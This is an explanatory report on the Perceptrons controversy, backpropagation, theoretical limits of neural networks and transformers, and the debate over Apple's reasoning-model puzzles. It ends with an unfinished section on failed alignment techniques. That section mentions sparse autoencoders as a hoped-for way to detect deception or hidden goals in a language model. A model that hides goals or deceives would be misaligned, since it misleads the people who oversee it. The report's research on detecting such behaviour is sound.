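Teachers also compressed the result into a story about XOR. This is easy to document, but the clear examples come from after the revival of neural networks, when teachers needed a short reason why a successful method had once been out of favour. These examples explain how the legend has lasted much better than how it started.

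The people who repeated the story had something to gain from it. For symbolic AI researchers, a general proof justified having put the money into other approaches. Connectionists gained too, because overturning a famous proof is a greater triumph than finding a training method that earlier groups had looked for and not found. Papert thought the story's fairy-tale quality added to the excitement around the revival. Since both sides benefited from exaggerating what the book had proved, neither had much reason to correct the other. But their motives for repeating the claim are only indirect evidence of why other people believed it.

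The prestige of proof is the most natural explanation, but it has the least evidence behind it. Papert remarked that arguments about what a simple mechanism could never achieve had seldom been as rigorous as the mathematics he was used to. Theorems must have stood out, and readers who couldn't follow them couldn't tell the proofs from Minsky and Papert's opinions. Yet Rich and Ginsberg dismissed neural networks for other reasons. Firmer evidence would have to come from students or officials of the 1970s who could say which theorem they had heard about and what they thought it ruled out.

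## Which of the book's warnings did trained multilayer networks overturn?

In 1969 Minsky and Papert left open the possibility that someone would find a good way to train networks with several layers. By 1985 the psychologist David Rumelhart and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had a method, backpropagation, that worked on small problems. Nearly all of today's neural networks learn by some version of it. Backpropagation refuted none of the book's theorems, but it made the other warnings testable. Minsky and Papert added several new warnings when they reissued the book in 1988.

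### How backpropagation works

Because an all-or-nothing unit has no slope to follow, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, replaced the sudden jump with a smooth rise. Their unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias (a threshold with its sign reversed) to get a sum s, and its output is

1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The output o is close to 0 when s is very negative, ½ when s is 0 and close to 1 when s is large. It changes with s at the rate o(1 − o). A unit that just passed on its sum would also respond smoothly, but several layers of such units can compute only what one layer can.

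Take the network that Rumelhart and his colleagues used for exclusive or (XOR). Two inputs feed a hidden unit, and the inputs and the hidden unit all feed the output unit. Suppose every weight is 1, except for a weight of −1 from the hidden unit to the output unit. The hidden unit's bias is −1 and the output unit's is 0. Both inputs are on, so the right answer t is 0. One correction goes like this:

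1. *Forward pass.* The hidden unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so its output h is 0.73. The output unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 0.73 = 1.27, so its output o is 0.78.
2. *Error.* The squared error, halved for convenience, is ½(t − o)² = 0.30.
3. *Signal at the output unit.* This is (t − o) × o(1 − o) = −0.13. It is negative because the unit's sum ought to fall.
4. *Signal at the hidden unit.* The hidden unit affects the error only through its weight of −1 to the output unit. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along that route, which gives −0.13 × (−1) × h(1 − h) = 0.026. It is positive because this unit holds the output down, so it ought to be more active.
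5. *Weight change.* Each weight changes by η × (the signal at the unit it feeds) × (the input it carried), where η is the step size. With η = 0.5, the two direct weights fall to 0.93, the weight from the hidden unit goes to −1.05, and the weights into the hidden unit rise to 1.01. The biases change in the same way, as weights on an input that is always 1.

The same two inputs now produce 0.74 instead of 0.78. When a hidden unit feeds several others, its signal is the sum of the contributions through each of them, and the calculation can continue backward through any number of layers. This solves Rosenblatt's problem of deciding how much each unit in the middle contributed to a mistake. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Nudging each weight separately to see whether the error falls would take a million forward passes for a single correction in a network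 with a million weights.

The weights have to start at small random values, because if they start equal, the hidden units never become different. Rosenblatt had found this problem and made every correction random to avoid it, but with backpropagation only the starting weights need to be random.

Others had the idea earlier. The online course chapter *Historical Context and Timeline* credits Shun-ichi Amari with proposing gradient descent for multilayer networks in 1967. Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired*, gives the best claim to the invention to Paul Werbos, who described the method in his 1974 thesis. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had each arrived at something similar by 1985.

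### What the small networks learned

The main experiments used very small networks and a great deal of repetition. A sweep is one pass through all the possible inputs.

| Task | Hidden units | Sweeps | Inputs per sweep | Total presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 558 | 4 | 2,232 |
| Parity of four points | 4 | 2,825 | 16 | 45,200 |
| Symmetry of six points, 1985 run | 2 | 1,208 | 64 | 77,312 |
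| Symmetry of six points, 1986 run | 2 | 1,425 | 64 | 91,200 |
| Adding two two-bit numbers | 3 | 3,020 | 16 | 48,320 |

The hidden unit in this trained network came on when both inputs were off, whereas in a hand-built XOR network it usually detects that both are on. The published weights give outputs of about 0.10 when both inputs are off, 0.88 when only one is on and 0.11 when both are on. These are close to the experimenters' targets of 0.1 and 0.9, which they chose because the units can reach exactly 0 or 1 only with infinite weights.

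For parity, the hidden units learned to count white points. This was Minsky and Papert's own construction for a machine with two layers of threshold units, except that theirs counted black points. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they hadn't thought of this solution until the network found it.

The symmetry network had to detect whether a row of six points was its own mirror image. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) printed its weights in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. For each of the two hidden units, points in mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so every symmetric row gave a sum of zero and left both units off. The sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, like the places of a binary number, so each of the eight possible half-rows produced a different sum that only its mirror image could cancel.

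Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves, although a better set exists. In hundreds of runs on XOR, the network got stuck twice. Both times it had two hidden units and no direct connections, and it still output 0.5 for two of the four inputs after 6,587 presentations of each. On addition, a network with two hidden units, the minimum needed, got stuck about half the time and gave 4 as the sum of 3 and 3. With a third hidden unit, it did not get stuck in any run.

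All these networks trained on every possible input, so their success doesn't show whether they could handle new ones. Two other experiments tested networks on inputs they hadn't seen. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in the book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, described a network that had to complete 25 short sequences, in which the first two items determined the other four. After training on 20 of the sequences, it completed four of the remaining five correctly, and all five on a second run. Another network learned the relationships in two family trees from 100 of the 104 facts, and then supplied the other four. These results are encouraging, but they come from only nine test items.

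The chapter ends by quoting Minsky and Papert's passage about sterility and claiming to have answered them. Rumelhart and his colleagues conceded, however, that they could not guarantee a solution to every solvable problem, and rested their case on what happened "as a practical matter". Minsky and Papert had wondered in 1969 whether someone would discover a powerful convergence theorem. Nobody had, but the new method kept working on small problems.

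### The reply of 1988

Minsky and Papert responded in a new prologue and epilogue to the expanded edition. They accepted that their theorems did not apply unchanged to networks with trained hidden units, but they expected the phenomena behind the theorems to persist. They thought some tasks would still require far more resources than others, and that these requirements would still grow quickly with size.

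Backpropagation could not overturn the book's theorems, because they don't depend on how a machine gets its weights. The simplest example concerns a machine even weaker than a perceptron, which accepts a figure only if it passes every one of a set of tests, each looking at no more than k points. Minsky and Papert proved that no such machine can recognise connectedness. If two parallel black bars are separated by an empty row of more than k squares, the figure is disconnected, so at least one test must reject it. That test can't look at every square in the row. If we blacken one that it doesn't look at, the bars become connected, but the test still rejects the figure. Backpropagation could overturn only the book's predictions about machines that the theorems did not cover.

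Minsky and Papert expected that putting several skills into the same network would remain difficult. Papert's essay, on Daily Papert, treats XOR as a mild case. A network can easily learn to answer yes to one-zero or to zero-one, but learning both is much harder. He recalled the book's proof that for some perceptrons the extra difficulty can be arbitrarily large, and he wanted researchers to assume that new networks had the same fault until somebody proved otherwise. Modern networks do have this fault, since training on a new task can damage performance on an old one, but it has turned out to be manageable. A single language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions about chemistry with one set of weights, and training on many subjects at once often helps with each of them.

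Minsky and Papert pointed out that the weights in the symmetry network grow exponentially with the length of the row. This is true of the solution the network learned. With six points, the largest weight is four times the smallest. With 20 points it would be 512 times the smallest, and with 200 points the ratio would have about 30 digits. But the growth comes from having only two hidden units, each of which has to summarise half the row in one number. If every mirror-image pair has two hidden units of its own, one that fires if only the left point is black and one that fires if only the right point is, every weight can be 1 or −1. A row of 20 points then needs 20 hidden units.

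Later designers generally avoided this problem by making their networks larger instead of their weights more precise. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in little more than four bits each, which allows only 16 basic values. The observation was right about the small network but a poor guide to large ones.

Backpropagation computes which changes to a network's weights would reduce its error. Minsky and Papert complained that connectionists treated it as more than that, and predicted that it would stall on large problems, like other hill-climbing methods. But in 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues had already reported that they met bad local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They suggested that extra connections create paths around the barriers that form these minima. Experience since then has mostly supported this, and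 very large networks are often easier to train than small ones.

Hill-climbing did stall in deep networks, though for another reason. The factor o(1 − o) is never more than ¼. A signal that passes back through ten layers is multiplied by ten such factors, so unless large weights compensate, it shrinks to less than a millionth of its size and the early layers hardly learn. This was a serious obstacle through the 1990s and 2000s. Researchers overcame it with better starting weights, connections that skip layers and units with a steeper response, and by 2015 they were training networks of more than 150 layers. There was good reason to doubt that the method, as published in 1986, could train very deep networks.

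Minsky and Papert feared that on large problems, sampling noise in the estimate of the error's slope would obscure the signal. With six points, training can easily add up the error over all 64 figures before changing the weights. The Mark I's 400 photocells allow about 10^120 figures, so realistic training has to estimate the slope from a sample.

As a general forecast, this failed badly. Averaging over n examples reduces the noise by a factor of √n, and a long series of small steps does much of the averaging by itself. *The Resilience of the Perceptron*, an undated Princeton University talk abstract, describes the stochastic gradient method, which works from single examples or small samples, as the "workhorse tool" for training speech and vision systems, and counts Rosenblatt's learning rule as an early form of it. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a language model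 with about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion fragments of text. Each step used a tiny share of that text, and the company reported no sudden jumps in the error during training.

Papert made the strongest objection to connectionists' reliance on toy problems. He wrote that their recent theory might be "built on quicksand", because nobody had a theoretical reason to expect the same performance on problems of realistic size. He thought networks scaled as badly as programs that search by brute force.

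This was a fair description of the evidence in 1988. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted they had not yet tried many very complex problems. But Papert's lack of a theory that networks would scale was also weak evidence that they wouldn't, and larger trials soon began to succeed. In 1989 Le Cun and others at Bell Laboratories trained a network on 7,291 handwritten digits from the US mail, and it misread about 5 per cent of 2,007 new ones. In 2012 a network with 60 million weights learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15 per cent of test pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the best rival method.

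One of the toy problems showed how this would happen. The network had to tell a T made of five squares from a C made of five squares, in any position and any of four orientations. Minsky and Papert had shown that this takes order 3, because the two shapes contain the same distances between pairs of squares. Rumelhart and his colleagues gave each hidden unit a window of three by three points and made all the hidden units use identical weights, so whatever the network learned in one place applied everywhere. It needed between 5,000 and 10,000 presentations of the eight shapes to learn the task. In the most common solution, any part of a letter in a unit's window switched the unit off. The T is less compact, so it switched off 21 units, while the C switched off 20.

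Le Cun's digit reader and the 2012 photograph classifier shared their weights in the same way. By sharing weights, the designers built in some of the prior structure that Minsky and Papert had insisted in 1969 was necessary for learning at a useful speed. This part of the book's argument held up much better than its forecasts, though it was never an argument against multilayer networks.

### Only problems of low order?

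Minsky and Papert's objections rested on a more general conjecture that no procedure of this kind would work well on large networks unless the problem was of low order, meaning that one could solve it by weighing evidence from small groups of points.

Minsky and Papert had a good argument that parity would be hard to learn. Suppose a hidden unit receives all the points except one. Changing that point always reverses the right answer but has no effect on the unit, so over all possible figures the unit's output is uncorrelated with the answer. A partly trained network that hasn't yet combined every point therefore gets no signal that it is getting closer. The first measurements supported this argument. In 1988 Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens trained networks on the parity of two to eight points, tuning the settings for each size, and found that the training time grew roughly as 4^n for n points.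 If that rate held, going from four points to 20 would multiply the time by about four billion. Later theory has confirmed that parity on many points is hard for gradient methods when the network is given only the inputs and the final answers.

For most other tasks, the conjecture is difficult to test because nobody knows their order. If "low order" means the exact order defined in the book, the conjecture has almost certainly failed. A rule that identified dogs in photographs without error is very unlikely to be a tally of small groups of pixels. A defender could reply that a low-order rule might be right most of the time, and that this is all the networks have learned. But that defense needs a way to measure approximate order before seeing whether a network succeeds. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any success by saying the problem must have been easy.

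The board game Go is a fairer test because it depends on connectedness. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a single group, and the group is captured when no empty point is next to any part of it. Since 2017, programs that combine trained networks with search have played better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, however, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. It won largely by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones. KataGo did not detect that the ring was about to be captured. Gradient descent could therefore handle a task full of high-order structure, which Minsky and Papert did not expect, but the program had a weakness closely related to connectedness, where they would have looked for one.

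Language models are even harder to reconcile with the conjecture. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. If "low order" is defined broadly enough to include this work, the term loses most of its meaning.

### A sympathetic reading and a hostile one

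Léon Bottou, who spent much of his career on stochastic gradient methods, first read *Perceptrons* in the late 1980s and reread it when neural networks had returned as deep learning. He presented his rereading in a 2015 talk, *Perceptrons Revisited*, and after Minsky's death the publisher asked him to introduce a reissue. In his foreword to that reissue of the 1988 expanded edition, Bottou (2017) called whether the book killed perceptron research "the wrong question". He asked instead what Minsky and Papert understood that was missing from the research of the 1960s and the 1980s, and was probably missing from deep learning too.

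In his talk, he contrasted computer science with cybernetics, arguing that a perceptron is a machine and not an algorithm. He then discussed how researchers build on each other's work. A programmer can use somebody else's sorting routine in a larger program without knowing how it works. In the 1960s or the 1980s, someone who had trained a network for one task had little to pass on to a colleague with a different task, who would usually start again from random weights. The AND/OR theorem gives this complaint a mathematical form, since two predicates that are each easy for a single layer can be very hard to combine.

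In his summary of the talk, Bottou notes that this part anticipated foundation models, the large networks that one group trains on broad data and many others then adapt. I think this is the most interesting defence of the book, because it doesn't depend on any of the forecasts having come true. But it only partly vindicates the book, because although foundation models did supply the missing way of building on earlier work, they came from training larger networks by gradient descent, the method Minsky and Papert expected to fail at scale.

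Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* is much less forgiving. Liu sees a common thread in Minsky and Papert's writing, a belief that neural networks would not scale, and thinks later history refuted it. Liu has the better case on the 1988 forecasts. Minsky and Papert had a rigorous theory of one layer and a handful of small experiments by other people, yet they drew confident expectations from these about networks a million times larger. Minsky still defended a version of those expectations in a 2011 interview, when banks were already using networks to read handwriting on cheques. Liu's verdict is less convincing for parity, where training time did explode as expected.

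Bottou and Liu disagree less than their tone suggests. Bottou is mainly interested in the questions Minsky and Papert asked about computation, while Liu is mainly interested in the answers they gave about neural networks.

### Could the revival have come earlier?

Papert concluded that the revival of neural networks in the 1980s was mostly cultural. The usual explanation was that earlier computers had been too weak and that nobody had known how to train several layers. Papert replied that the influential demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He thought supercomputers contributed more to the revival's image than to its results.

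He was right about the demonstrations. The symmetry network has 17 adjustable numbers, including the biases, and training it for 91,200 presentations takes about 15 million arithmetic operations. The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt's team used for the 1958 press demonstration could do roughly 10,000 operations a second, so it would have finished the training in under half an hour.

Liu makes a similar claim about NETtalk, a much more impressive system that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the mid-1980s. NETtalk learned to pronounce English text from examples. It took seven letters at a time as input and produced the sound of the middle one. Liu estimates that training it would have taken about a month on a 1960s computer. In a reply to a reader, Liu used a network with about 100 units in each layer and 20,000 weights as the test case.

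A rough count supports the estimate. NETtalk had about 18,600 weights, and training on each letter takes perhaps six operations per weight for the forward and backward passes combined. Fifty repetitions of a text of about 1,000 words, roughly the training that Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported, take nearly 30 billion operations. That would take about a month on the 704, or three days on the IBM 7090, which came out around 1960. The weights would have fitted in either machine's memory.

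The hardware objection is stronger as an argument about money. A 7090 rented for more than $60,000 a month, while the Office of Naval Research could offer a project $40,000 or $50,000. A project might have been able to afford a three-day run, but nobody gets such a network right on the first attempt. Rumelhart's group trained XOR networks hundreds of times and learned which step sizes worked and how many hidden units to allow. In the 1960s only a few favoured centres had enough computer time for such trial and error, and most of them were committed to symbolic AI.

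The objection is even stronger for the systems that made neural networks dominant. Training the 2012 photograph classifier took around 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken a 7090 well over 100,000 years. It also required 1.2 million labelled photographs, which its designers could get only because people had put so many pictures on the internet.

If Papert is right that the experiments of 1986 were possible in 1970, weak computers can't explain why nobody did them then. The lack of a method and the discouragement of researchers must explain more of the delay, though Papert didn't draw this conclusion. Widrow and Hoff were close to the method in 1960. They were following the slope of an error, and needed a smooth unit and the chain rule to extend the idea back through a second layer. Liu attributes the long resistance to backpropagation to a belief that neurons only fire or stay silent,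 a wish to build logic circuits, a fear of local minima, and bad luck. The first two go back to McCulloch and Pitts in 1943, so Minsky and Papert can't have caused them, though they did nothing to weaken them.

With an earlier start, researchers would probably have run the small experiments, and perhaps built a system to read handwritten digits, at least ten years sooner. They could not have built the large networks sooner, whatever they believed about perceptrons, because those networks required cheap computing.

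## Do limits of this kind hold for today's networks?

Some do, but they now concern whether training can find the right weights and how many units and layers a network needs, whereas the 1969 theorems are about what a network can represent. A small network can represent parity, but in some settings learning it is almost impossible. Connectedness seems to need a fairly deep network, but one much shallower than Minsky expected.

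### Parity with the relevant points hidden

Suppose the retina has 100 points, and the right answer is the parity of a secret selection of them. The learner sees random figures, each with its right answer, and has to work out which points were selected. The network can represent the answer, since anyone who knew the selection could build it with one hidden unit per selected point.

A learner that guesses the selection almost correctly still does no better than chance. If the selection has ten points and the learner has found nine, the parity of those nine matches the right answer on exactly half of all figures. The parities of any two different selections also agree on exactly half. As with parity on the whole retina, any function that ignores even one of the selected points is uncorrelated with the answer.

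Gradient descent needs small improvements to follow, and here there are almost none. Code the right answer y as 1 for odd and −1 for even, and let g be the rate at which the network's output changes with some weight, which varies from figure to figure. The right answers affect the slope of the squared error only through the average of y × g over the figures. On n points there are 2ⁿ possible selections. Because their parities are all uncorrelated with one another, g can't line up well with more than a few of them. If we square the average of y × g for each possible selection, the squares add up to exactly the average of g². So, taking the mean over all possible secrets:

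mean of (average of y × g)² = (average of g²) / 2ⁿ

With 100 points, 2ⁿ is about 10^30, so the useful part of the slope is typically about 10^15 times smaller than g. An estimate from N random examples has noise of about 1/√N, relative to g, so the learner would need roughly 10^30 examples to tell which way to move. The problem is milder if only a few points count. There are 161,700 ways to choose three points out of 100, which is manageable, but about 17 trillion ways to choose ten.

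The examples contain enough information to work out which points count. Suppose there are three points, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the points that count and 0 for the others. If only the first two points are black and the answer is "odd", then s₁ + s₂ is odd. If only the last two are black and the answer is again "odd", then s₂ + s₃ is odd. If all three are black and the answer is "even", then s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. Comparing the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1, and then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. For 100 points, a couple of hundred examples and about a million steps of this algebra are almost certain to identify the points that count, provided the answers contain no mistakes. So the difficulty lies with methods that learn from averages over many examples at limited precision, as ordinary gradient training does.

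Showing the learner some intermediate steps removes the difficulty. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. It proved that any finite-precision gradient method needs a great many iterations if training uses only the final answers. When training also scored intermediate parities, and the model received the correct result of each step before attempting the next, a single gradient update was enough. The model could also learn efficiently while generating all the steps itself, but then it needed extra data to check them.

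Counting the candidates makes this less surprising. Suppose eight of the 100 points matter. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight points, but their parity can be computed in seven steps, each combining two items that are either points or results of earlier steps. If training scores each step separately, the learner only has to find the right pair at each step, out of at most 5,565.

But in this problem, only someone who already knows the secret selection can write down the steps. The result therefore fits Minsky and Papert's view that fast learning needs prior structure, which here comes from the training data. Language models learn from many worked solutions written by people, so they can find the parity of a string by keeping a running count, or write a program that does the algebra above, without having to discover either method from answers alone.

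### Connectedness in 31 layers

In November 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a blog post repeating the story that Minsky and Papert killed off neural network research with XOR. A commenter using the name Marvin Minsky replied that Yudkowsky had evidently not read the book. The comment, now on the forum LessWrong, also claimed that even a multilayer network can't tell whether a figure is in one piece unless it has about as many layers as the retina has points, because a network without loops "cannot do the needed recursion". The commenter admitted having no decent proof and wanted to see one. Yudkowsky replied but didn't dispute the claim about layers.

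MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* dates the post to 17 November 2008, so the comment can't be older than that. A user name is weak evidence of who wrote the comment, but it was probably Minsky. The comment cites the book by page and, like Minsky in his January 2011 interview, complains of a "rumor" that more layers had overcome the old limits.

Whoever wrote it, the claim is wrong. A network can find out which points are connected without following a path one step at a time:

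1. For each pair of neighbouring points, a unit in the first layer fires if both are black. Another unit for each single point fires if that point is black. Together they form a table of which points are linked by a path of at most one step.
2. For every three points i, k and j, a unit in the next layer fires if the table links i to k and k to j. In the layer after that, the unit for i and j fires if any such k exists. The table now covers paths of up to two steps.
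3. Repeating these two layers doubles the reach each time, to four steps, then eight, and so on.
4. At the end, one layer looks for pairs of black points without a link, and the output unit answers yes if there are none.

The middle part repeatedly squares the adjacency matrix, the table that records which points are neighbours. On a retina of 10,000 points, no path needs more than 9,999 steps. Thirteen squarings cover paths of up to 8,192 steps and 14 cover paths of up to 16,384, so 14 are enough. Each squaring takes two layers, which makes 28, and the first layer and the last two bring the total to 31.

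This network is enormous. Each squaring needs one unit for every triple of points, or 10^12 units, so the whole network has about 14 trillion. But its size grows only slightly faster than the cube of the number of points, whereas the count of closed curves that Minsky and Papert had in mind for two layers grows exponentially. The network that spreads a mark from neighbour to neighbour needs only 100 million units, but about 10,000 layers.

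Minsky's estimate is much closer for networks in which information travels only between neighbours. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contrasts transformers with graph neural networks that pass messages only along the links of a graph. To decide whether a graph is connected, those networks need a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size. Transformers can do it with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the size, because any position can get information from any other.

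Minsky and Papert had called connectedness serial by nature, and complexity theory supports a weaker version of this claim. The essay *Minsky The Theorist* notes that connectedness is at least as hard as parity and is complete for deterministic logarithmic space. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a program can solve while storing only a few positions in its input, as the book's boundary-tracing program did. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot solve such problems at every input size unless the number of units grows extremely fast.

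### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from other positions to each position, and the layer then updates the numbers there. Designers fix the number of layers in advance, regardless of the text's length.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) summarises what this fixed depth rules out. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that attention of fixed depth handles periodic patterns, such as parity, and nested patterns poorly. Roughly, flipping one symbol in a long text barely changes an average over the whole text, but it always reverses the parity. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that standard transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that threshold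 units can solve in a fixed number of layers, with a number of units that grows only as a power of the input's length. Researchers are now studying the limits of many-layered networks without loops, as Minsky had wanted, and they define those limits in terms of threshold units, which the perceptron also used.

The bound applies to one model facing inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked what happens if depth may grow slightly with the input. They proved that an idealised transformer can decide whether two points of an n-point graph are connected by using

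18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Their construction uses the same squaring trick, with two layers per doubling. For 10,000 points it takes 46 layers.

They solved the formula for the largest graph that an ordinary model has enough layers to handle. The limit is 128 points for 32 layers, as in the smaller Llama models, and 2.1 billion for the 80 layers of a larger Llama. They call the second limit practically unbounded, which is true if depth is the only constraint. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph of n points. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion, which no computer could hold.

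Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds such solutions, using a different task: tracking a long series of rearrangements of five objects. They trained models on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest stretch over which each stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. On their fitted curve, six layers handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310, so each doubling of the length requires roughly five more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements, though that estimate rests on just four widths. For this task at least, training found solutions nearly as efficient as the theory allows. For connectedness, success depends more on the training examples, since *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* finds that transformers learn a real algorithm only from the right data.

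Written-out reasoning is the other way around the limit. Each step a language model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so its output returns to its input, forming a loop of the kind Minsky thought necessary. A few steps don't help much, because a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a polynomial number of steps is enough for any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to the 2008 comment, networks with loops might detect some topological features, but there was no reason to think backpropagation would work on them. Language models trained by backpropagation now routinely write thousands of intermediate steps.

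### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested the limits of such written reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

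The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, failures began at around seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

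Part of the evidence was plainly faulty. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without leaving anyone in the wrong company. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The test had still counted these cases as failures. The Apple team dropped them from a revised version, but argued that their conclusion stood because models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. That wasn't true of every model. When Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases, it handled even 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had real trouble only with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

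Lawsen's other objection, that the models ran out of tokens, is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the collapse came well before 12. The first version of the reply put the limit much lower, on the mistaken assumption that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. In a separate set of Hanoi tests, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no answers cut short. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still failed at around eight disks.

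The length of the answer is a more ordinary explanation for the falling effort. Lawrence Chan reran the Hanoi test for the essay *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that doing the task by hand would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. The model failed to do what the prompt asked, but this is poor evidence that it didn't understand the puzzle. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials.

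Much of the sudden collapse could also come from a steady rate of small slips. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, its chance of a perfect solution looks like this:

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Shojaee and colleagues objected that one model still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. That doesn't settle the matter, because a model without randomness can still make mistakes. Their better evidence is that Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. A constant error rate wouldn't produce that pattern, so the table can't fully explain the results.

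If slips are the main problem, checking each move should help, and it does. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their system gives each move to a fresh call of a language model, which sees only the current position. It samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, and throws away any answer with warning signs such as a badly formed output. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

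1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a one in three chance of making all million moves without an error. A lead of four raises the chance to about 99 per cent. Fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

This doesn't refute the original measurement, because a system of a million separate calls is different from one model writing one long answer. People also divided the task into steps in advance, much as the trainer supplies the intermediate parities in Kim and Suzuki's proof. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good division on its own. But the result shows that the limit applied to a particular way of using the models. *LEAD* (2026) uses Hanoi and another of Apple's puzzles for a narrower test. It puts the best strategy for each puzzle in the prompt and tests only whether a model can carry it out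 over many steps.

Some readers had taken the measurement as a verdict. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, said the models' process "is not logical and intelligent". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted that remark in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* and concluded that large language models are no direct route to a general AI that could transform society for the good. He acknowledged that many people also fail with eight disks, a point similar to David Block's 1970 reply to Minsky and Papert, but thought a machine ought to be more reliable than people. His conclusion was narrower than the one in the legend of *Perceptrons*, since he said expressly that deep learning as a whole was not dead.

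Chan placed the Apple paper in a sixty-year line of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks, beginning with Minsky and Papert. Chan thinks such a claim needs a proof or a strong trend behind it, and must explain why researchers' efforts won't overcome the limit. The paper's result on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi came with neither a proof nor a strong trend. However, Chan gives only the short summary of the 1969 book, that it showed a single layer can't represent XOR.

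Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes how quickly the mood changed when reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, weeks after the Apple paper. Those problems need far fewer steps than a tall Tower of Hanoi, but the steps are much harder to find. The article also describes later work from the Santa Fe Institute, in which reasoning models did well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. A high score can therefore be as misleading as a collapse in accuracy, and interpreting either requires examining how the model got its answers.

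## What have researchers concluded when an alignment technique failed?

Researchers have mostly concluded that the particular technique fell short, though some have also moved people and time away from it. Two cases are well documented: sparse autoencoders, which are tools for reading what goes on inside a neural network, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. In both cases, people who had worked on the technique reported its shortcomings, whereas Minsky and Papert were criticising a rival programme. The comparison with *Perceptrons* is this report's own. Lawrence Chan did connect the 1969 book to Apple's paper on reasoning models, but he was writing about AI capabilities, not alignment.

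### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Alignment researchers hope to use it to detect deception or hidden goals that don't show in a model's answers.

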